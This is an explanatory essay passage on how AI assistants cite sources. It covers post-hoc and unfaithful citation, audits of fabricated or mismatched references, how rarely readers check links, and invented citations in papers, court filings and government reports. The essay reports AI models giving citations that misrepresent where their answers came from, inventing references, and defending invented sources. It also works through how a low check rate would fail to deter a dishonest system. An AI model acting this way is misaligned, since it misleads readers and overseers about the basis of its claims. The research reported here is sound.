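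A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes from citing while writing. Searching for sources to support a finished sentence tends to find ones that agree with it. If the evidence is mixed, the search may miss the sources that disagree, and the answer won't change unless the system has a step for revising it.

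Users can cause this themselves by asking for references to an answer they already have. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search on, how to treat open fractures, then asked for three PubMed references for each of the 15 topics in its answer. Of the 45 references, 11 were fully accurate, 19 were real articles with errors in the details, and 15 could not be verified as PubMed articles. All 30 real references were relevant to their topics, but eight of the 11 accurate ones were the same review article, cited under eight different topics. The study covered one session with one model, so these rates may not generalise.

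### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score an answer's citations with two numbers. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of the answer's statements that have a supporting citation.

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their statements. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the assistant deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%, although the answer's statements haven't changed. If it keeps only its safest citation, precision is 100% but recall falls to 10%. Precision means little without recall, because a system can get perfect precision and look careful by citing only what is easy to source.

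Neither score depends on which statements matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model was asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeated the question, and none for "three months", which was the answer. In the ibuprofen answer, five good citations on how the drug relieves pain would raise both scores without helping anyone check the warning about kidneys.

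The failure rate also depends on whether a study counts statements or whole responses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30% of medical statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from their sources, and that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported. The second figure can be higher because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. If 30% of statements lack support, independently of one another, only about 17% of five-statement responses will be fully supported.

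### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call it *faithful* only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the answer came from its training and the model then picked a document that matched, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The reader sees the same text in both cases. A model that post-rationalizes might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

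"Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions" (2024) reports a test of whether a model cites the documents it used. The researchers took a few words from the model's answer, added them to a document it had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. If a model cites what it used, the added words should not make it switch to the altered document. Command R+, a model built for retrieval, cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases.

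Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

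The planted words drew the citation away in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further to search and give correct answers did no better. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points but would probably have detected a seven-point change. Rewarding correct answers does not specifically train a model to cite the document it used.

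Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which slightly overstates what their experiment shows. The experiment measures how often four planted words can change a citation, and a model might behave differently when nobody has tampered with its documents. The test could also miss unfaithful citations, because if a model answers from memory and then carefully picks the best matching document, the planted words would never change its citation.

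Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts of the network affected whether the model gave a citation. This depended a lot on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The network's activity at the answer mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. The processes that produce answers and citations in this model therefore seem to be partly separate. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, tested here on one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

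An unfaithful citation can be just as useful as a faithful one to a reader who only wants to know whether one sentence is true. Human authors also add references for things they already believed. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to draw conclusions about the rest of the answer. If the assistant wrote its sentence about kidneys by reading the trial, its other sentences may come from documents too. But if it wrote everything from memory and then found a source for one sentence, that citation is little evidence about the uncited sentences.

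### Audits of news answers

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They asked the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted. Four of the six answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

Chatbots that cited more often were not reliably more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, with at least one link in 84.7% of its answers, but was third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%. Across all six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). With only six chatbots, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the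 study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The study also compared chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show whether any one chatbot's cited answers are more accurate than its uncited ones.

In 71.5% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material or had found a source on the same subject with different details. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots relied on English-language maritime reports that gave 10% to 12%. A reader who followed such a citation would find that the source supports the answer, and would notice the problem only if they knew that another source gave a different figure.

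### Audits of deep-research reports

Deep-research agents run many searches and write long reports with dozens of links. Rao and colleagues checked the links of two such agents, from Google and OpenAI, and of eight models with ordinary web search. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy and so had probably never existed. The deep-research agents apparently invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other models. Google's agent accounts for most of that gap, with a rate of 13.3% compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier.

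Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models and also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Fourteen models with search tools wrote reports on 130 research questions. A program opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table gives the results for five of the models.

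| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The models' links work at about the same rate, but the linked pages support some models' claims much more often than others'. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject will miss most of the bad citations.

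More searching made the cited pages less likely to support the models' claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages throughout. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

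The method may overstate how often citations fail. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those the model hadn't meant it to cover. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the absolute percentages, though the rule about uncited sentences would lower the score of a model that cites once at the end of each paragraph more than that of a model that cites every sentence.

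### Medical audits

Fabrication rates in recent medical audits range from zero to one half. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool fabricated a reference when cardiologists asked for up to ten articles on a topic. When the researchers asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated. These all came after the eleventh item, and nearly all were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested the longest list. Asking for long lists seems to encourage fabrication, at least on newer topics.

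*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports much worse results for neurocritical care, a small specialty, where 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's did not exist. The made-up references included clinical trials and guideline updates with plausible authors and page numbers.

Small errors in citations are more common than fabricated references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders put 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines to the model and received 2,736 references. The model had fabricated 7.1% of them, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and 8% of queries produced a list without any errors. The most common error was a wrong PubMed identifier, in 37% of references. A reader who clicked on one would reach a different article and might conclude that the model had invented a study that exists.

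When newer models search, they seem to cite the wrong paper more often than an invented one. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes how Shin and colleagues audited 270 cardiology reviews written by three models with web search. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the problem cases, a valid identifier led to a different article. Only 0.6% of the problem cases were fabrications. This fits Jeong's result for biomedical agents. Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from memory, so comparing the two studies also shows how much search changes the kind of error.

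### What the presence of a citation predicts

The presence of a citation is weak evidence that an answer is true, partly because current systems cite something almost every time. GPT-5 gave a source in 97.8% of its news answers, and 85.0% of all its news answers were right. The accuracy of its cited answers must therefore have been between 84.7% (if every uncited answer was right) and 86.9% (if every uncited answer was wrong). So seeing a citation could have changed a reader's confidence in GPT-5's answer by two percentage points at most. Citations might be more informative in everyday use, where nobody has told the chatbot to provide them and it may omit them more often.

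The number of citations is no better a guide. On the expert questions that Rao and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's. Systems that cite more may be less selective about what they include.

Reading the cited page tells a reader more than checking that the link works. Suppose a reader knows that a report came from either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 Mini and wants to know which. A working link doesn't help, because 98.7% of Claude's links work and 99.3% of GPT-5 Mini's do, a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Finding that the page supports the claim helps more, because this is true of 76.8% of Claude's claims and 38.9% of GPT-5 Mini's, a ratio of about 2. Five such findings multiply the odds that Claude wrote the report by about 30, if the checks are independent. The models differ here in the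 quality of their sourcing, and neither need be dishonest. But an honest assistant and a careless one with the same search tool would also both produce working links, so a reader who only clicks will have trouble telling them apart.

A claim can be false even when the cited source supports it, if that source is wrong or unrepresentative. Claims with bad citations can also be true, like the vaccine figure that was cited to an eye study. A reader who finds a bad citation therefore learns that it doesn't support the claim, but has to check other sources to find out whether the claim is true.

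## What checking costs readers, and how often they do it

To check the assistant's warning about ibuprofen and kidneys against the linked trial, a reader has to open the trial, find the relevant passage, understand it and judge whether it supports the warning. Some readers can't do all of this, and the rest usually don't check.

### The four parts of a check

Almost anyone can open a source in a few seconds, unless it is behind a paywall. This is slightly harder on a phone, where Google's AI summaries may show no sources until the reader expands the summary (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*).

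Finding the relevant passage takes time and access to the full text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether an AI tool had correctly extracted facts from short popular-science articles. People took 45.8 seconds per correct judgment when they had the whole article and 33.0 seconds when they saw only three paragraphs that a search program had picked out, so finding the right part took perhaps 13 seconds. It would take much longer in a clinical trial report, where the relevant figure may be in a table near the end.

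Readers often need training to understand a cited passage. A trial might report kidney function as a change in the estimated glomerular filtration rate, with a confidence interval. A pharmacist can read that easily, but a patient may have to look up both terms and could still misread the result.

To judge whether a source supports a claim, the reader has to compare the cited passage with the sentence that cites it, checking, for example, whether a trial used the same drug, at a similar dose, in similar patients. An expert can do this best, but a layperson can notice a gross mismatch if they look for one. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that observed 20 people at a university using Microsoft's Copilot. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and opened a link that seemed trustworthy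 because it came from a National Health Service trust. The participant didn't notice that "THYME" was part of an acronym, on a site that trains people to talk to someone in distress, until the interviewer asked what the page was about. The participant still thought Copilot's claims about the herb were correct, because they sounded logical.

Even simple checks take noticeable time. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people used an AI system to help them answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. The people who opened sources may have been slower anyway, but an easy check could plausibly take a minute, which is about as long as many people would spend reading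 the answer.

### How often people open sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* has the best data on everyday behaviour. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

A click on a cited link is only a rough measure of checking. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it found those links by running the searches again in April, when the summary may have cited different pages. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, and some of them may have been checking the summary. Others may have checked it by running a new search. But someone who clicks on a cited link may just want to read more about the subject.

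When there was a summary, people clicked on ordinary results about half as often (8% of visits compared with 15%) and were more likely to end their browsing session. Chapekis and colleagues analysed the same data and found that both differences remained after accounting for the query's length and form and each person's habits. They caution that the data can't show that the summaries caused the differences. Google may show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, and people might not have clicked on anything after those searches anyway.

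People check more in experiments, where they know researchers are watching. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and assess the accuracy of their answers. The students moved the mouse over references at most 22% of the time and clicked on them at most 12% of the time, with the highest rates for ChatGPT. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare the chatbots reliably, but they rarely clicked even though their task was to judge accuracy.

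Making sources more visible may not be enough to get people to open them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compares several ways of displaying sources, including a sidebar, a footer and cards that appear when the user hovers over a citation. The design affected how participants explored the citations, but in every design they opened fewer than one full source per round on average.

People also differ widely in how often they check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each had sources for four questions; 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every question. Those 45 people (15%) accounted for 57% of the cases in which someone opened a source. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar split in *The Decision to Verify*, which used a browser extension to record the websites that 199 people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help.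 Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

People say they check fairly often. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always do. These reports may be consistent with the low click rates. The most common method in the survey was to look for more information online, and someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check.

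Many users question the chatbot instead of opening a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies in real conversations. About 369,000 responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for supporting evidence, asked whether the answer was right, or disputed it. The figure leaves out people who stopped replying, and the conversations aren't a representative sample.

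Asking "Are you sure?" also sends the question back to the system that made the claim, which may defend a source it invented or invent another. The users Biswas and Lin studied often had little else to check. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. That gap is large, though the records may have lost some links that users could see.

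### What citations do to trust

Citations make people trust an answer more, even if nobody opens them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI summaries to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some participants saw the answers with links and others without. The links increased trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. The researchers also varied whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid, but this made no significant difference to trust.

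The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, which concerned jobs and AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation. It was not significant for the question about vaccines, so the result may not carry over to medical answers. But each question had less data than the whole experiment, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than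 answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. The comparison of the three groups probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them.

The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations led to less trust than good ones, possibly because random citations were easier to spot than invented links on the right subject. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and an address about football would look odd under an answer about taxes.

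People moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check, although it showed only the page's address. People who checked trusted the answers less, which fits the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as a willingness to do without monitoring. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to check, so people may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have doubted it because of what they saw.

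Li and Aral found an apparently opposite pattern, in which people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more. But these people spent less time evaluating the answers, so many of their clicks may not have been attempts to check, which is another reason not to treat click rates as rates of checking.

Seymour and colleagues found a possible explanation for the extra trust when they interviewed participants. Most were satisfied to see citations and felt no need to open them if the answer seemed plausible. The researchers suggest that people at a university are used to accurate citations that support the text. If so, AI systems benefit from a reputation that human authors built. A dishonest system would also gain about as much trust from an invented link as an honest system gains from a real one, until somebody opens the link.

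### Whether checking helps

Good sources help people avoid errors, though less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues showed participants answers attributed to an AI system, and varied whether each answer was right, had an explanation and had links. When answers had no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. When answers had an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

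The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer there. Yet when Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so readers may do better on easier ones. They may do worse on medical claims that require training to understand.

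Other aids make checking faster but can make readers less critical. Irons and colleagues asked each participant to judge 15 extracted facts, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the whole article, one had the three retrieved paragraphs, and one had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| What readers saw | Seconds per correct judgment | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
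| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is an estimate from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 86% and did not differ significantly between groups. But people who read AI explanations did well mainly because they accepted nearly every answer, and most were right. They were much worse at noticing errors, which is the purpose of checking.

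The explanations may have done unusually badly because the researchers asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI had checked the answers. A model told to look for errors might have helped more. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, readers seemed to do best with the whole text, although its advantage over the paragraphs was not statistically significant.

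Yazan and colleagues showed each person six answers from a chatbot, three of them wrong, and let them use any website. Many people still accepted wrong answers, and they did so more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. People chose which tools to use, so this doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search.

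Labels describing an answer's reliability have had little effect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a confidence label or percentage, icons for sources, or no indicator.

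On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and that of incorrect answers at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. The indicators changed their impressions only slightly. People saw the sources only as part of a picture and couldn't open them, so the experiment didn't test how well sources work as a check.

When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, any effect of the indicators on trust disappeared, and the answer's correctness mattered a great deal. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Readers seem to penalise errors they know about, at least in what they say a few minutes later, but they mostly fail to find them.

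### What a 1% check rate deters

The risk of being caught deters deceit only if p > V/(V + L), where p is the probability of detection, V is the gain from deceit and L is the loss from being caught. If p is 1%, as one might infer from Pew's click rate, L would have to be more than 99 times V.

But readers who open a source don't always recognise a false claim. When Theta was wrong, 37% of the people who clicked gave the right answer. Some of them would have been right anyway, so 37% is a generous estimate of how often opening a source leads a reader to recognise a false claim. If we use that figure, p is 0.37%, and L has to be about 270 times V.

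Most summaries in Pew's data cited at least three sources, and the 1% is the chance that a reader clicks any of the first three. If only one of three links is bad, and a reader who opens one picks it at random, p falls to about 0.12% and L must be about 810 times V. An invented address would be easier to catch than a misrepresented trial because the link wouldn't work, although a reader might assume the page had moved.

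These figures cover only the risk that an individual reader poses. A developer may check far more citations during training and testing. Journalists, researchers and competitors may also look for faults, and one well-publicised case could harm a company much more than a single dissatisfied reader could. But if the sender expects only ordinary readers to check, the risk of being caught is probably too small to keep it honest.

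### Many readers of the same text

Rare checks can still expose a false claim if many people read the same text. Suppose 300 people read an article, and each has an independent 1% chance of checking a particular claim. The chance that nobody checks it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one person does. This protects readers of published texts even when almost all of them take the text on trust.

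The protection is weaker if readers often miss what is wrong. If each reader who checks has a 37% chance of recognising the error, the chance that at least one of the 300 detects it is 67%. In a survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), 44.4% said they would only verify a suspicious reference privately or ignore it. If only the other 55.6% of readers who detect the error report it, the chance that it becomes known falls to 46%. It would take about 1,450 readers to bring that chance back to 95%.

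Readers may also check less because they assume someone else already has. In the same survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. The calculation also assumes that people check independently. If they all open only the first link, and that link is sound, thousands of readers may never find the invented one further down.

AI assistants usually write a new answer for each person, so most of their claims have only one reader. Two people who ask about ibuprofen may get different answers because they worded the question differently or said different things earlier in the chat. Even the same question can produce different sources. Ouyang and Narechania asked each of 30 questions in five new chats and found that the number of references DeepSeek gave varied considerably, though Claude gave ten every time.

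Suppose an assistant gives 300 people separate answers, each citing a different invented study. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing, three will notice on average. Those three can correct their own answers, but the other 297 will go on believing in studies that nobody has looked for. If all 300 had instead read the same published article citing one invented study, a single reader's discovery could have led to a correction for everyone.

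Readers can still pool some of what they find. There is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 people catches the assistant inventing something, and others can learn of it if that person reports it. The developer could also collect these reports and change the model. But a single report about a private conversation is easy to dismiss as an isolated mistake, and other readers may be unable to reproduce it. If somebody gathers the reports, then, separate answers make it harder for readers to correct particular claims but have less effect on what they can learn about the system.

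### When it makes sense not to check

A reader who skips a check isn't necessarily careless. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, d the chance that a check would reveal this, H the harm that the reader would avoid and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

qdH > c.

If a check takes one minute, 5% of claims are false and the reader would catch 37% of the false ones by checking, a check is worthwhile only if relying on a false claim would do harm equivalent to losing at least 54 minutes. Advice on watering a snake plant probably doesn't meet that threshold, but advice on combining ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug easily could. If readers checked every claim, AI assistants would save them little time.

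People take the stakes into account to some extent. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said they double-check when the subject is important, and people in the experiment trusted the medical answers least. In interviews, people said they would be more likely to check sources for health questions and academic work.

Readers are less good at choosing to check the answers most likely to be wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, people opened its sources for 28.2% of its right answers and 27.9% of its wrong ones. A reader who relies on an assistant because it is usually right also needs to know how often it is right and on what kinds of question, since an assistant that is reliable on geography may still misreport clinical trials.

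Skipping a check can make sense for each reader but waste time for the group. Suppose 300 people read the same claim, which has a 5% chance of being false and would waste ten minutes of each reader's time if it were. A conclusive one-minute check would save a single reader half a minute on average, so nobody has a selfish reason to do it. If one person checked and told the others, the group would save 150 minutes on average.

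## Invented references in papers, courts and official reports

Ordinary readers rarely check an AI system's sources, but journals, preprint servers and courts have people whose job includes checking. If the risk of being caught keeps invented sources out of any documents, it should keep them out of papers and court filings.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for works that don't exist. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles.

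They searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to set aside entries that weren't academic references, and repaired titles the software had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for on Google Scholar.

Some real references fail every search because of formatting errors or because no database lists them. The share of references without a match was fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as ordinary error and attributed only the later excess to AI. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify them. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trends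 continued after August, when the data end.

Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, mainly because they counted only invented titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, describes a reference that their method would miss. Its title and conference were real, but every listed author was wrong and no paper started on the page it gave. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that authors copy from one another could pass. The estimate could be too high if something other than AI has made references harder to match since 2022. But papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which suggests that AI is the main cause.

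A second audit, published in the Lancet, gives much lower numbers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits. About 0.2% of papers (one in 458) were affected in 2025, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that the affected share has risen by at least 2 percentage points in each of their four collections. Part of the gap probably arises because the Lancet audit counts individual references, while Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess. The true rate in biomedicine is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten, but both audits show a steep rise. In the Lancet audit, the affected share rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

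The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among small teams and inexperienced authors. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. A reviewer usually sees one or two bad entries in a long, mostly sound list, which is the pattern least likely to expose the author.

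### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

Volunteer moderators screen papers before arXiv posts them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references appear in papers the moderators accept. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and the published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

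A reference subject to both filters at those rates would have a 67% chance of surviving. But the other 33% is not the detection probability p, because a reference can be removed without being caught. Moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and they may have rejected most of these papers for other faults. An author may also have dropped a reference while revising, without anyone noticing that it was invented. In either case, the author isn't penalized for inventing the reference.

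Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told the Indian news site ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

Peer reviewers mostly don't check citations. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more, most of them in AI and human–computer interaction. The interviewees checked a few citations that mattered to a paper's main argument or that interested them, and trusted the rest unless something looked wrong. One said perhaps three to five of a paper's hundred citations are truly important. Another said a reviewer who doesn't know the field well can't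 verify 90% of them. Several regarded checking as the author's responsibility.

In the survey, 87.7% of respondents cited lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, 63.1% had trouble finding the relevant passage in a source, and 40.4% had trouble getting access to the source. These obstacles mainly affect checking whether a source supports a claim. Checking that a source exists is quicker, but only 7.4% mentioned wanting a tool for it. Journals and conferences also give reviewers little direction. Of the 188 reviewers who read the guidelines, half had never seen any mention of verifying citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care about citations more than most, so reviewers in general may check even less.

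### From filing to sanction

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

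The best-known case began when a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a brief opposing dismissal. They had used ChatGPT for the research, and the brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers stood by the citations and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

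On 22 June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he largely blamed their decision to defend the citations after the other side questioned them.

Avianca paid its lawyers to look for weaknesses in the other side's brief, and a cited case that could not be found was a valuable discovery. A peer reviewer, by contrast, gains almost nothing by finding an invented reference. A brief also tends to depend on a few authorities, all in searchable databases, while a paper may have a hundred references, most of which hardly matter to its argument.

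Nobody knows what share of invented citations courts detect, because the database contains only the ones they noticed. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that the undetected ones are the most dangerous. When neither side has a lawyer, there is also no opposing lawyer to check the citations, and most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

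### Two official reports

Government reports often have no opponent or peer reviewer to check their references. On 22 May 2025, a White House commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. One listed a real epidemiologist, Katherine Keyes, as an author. The White House replaced the report the same day and blamed formatting problems. Officials did not confirm that AI had produced the references, although some of the web addresses contained traces of OpenAI's software.

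In July 2025, an Australian government department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte that cited invented sources. The department had commissioned the review to examine a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In early October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

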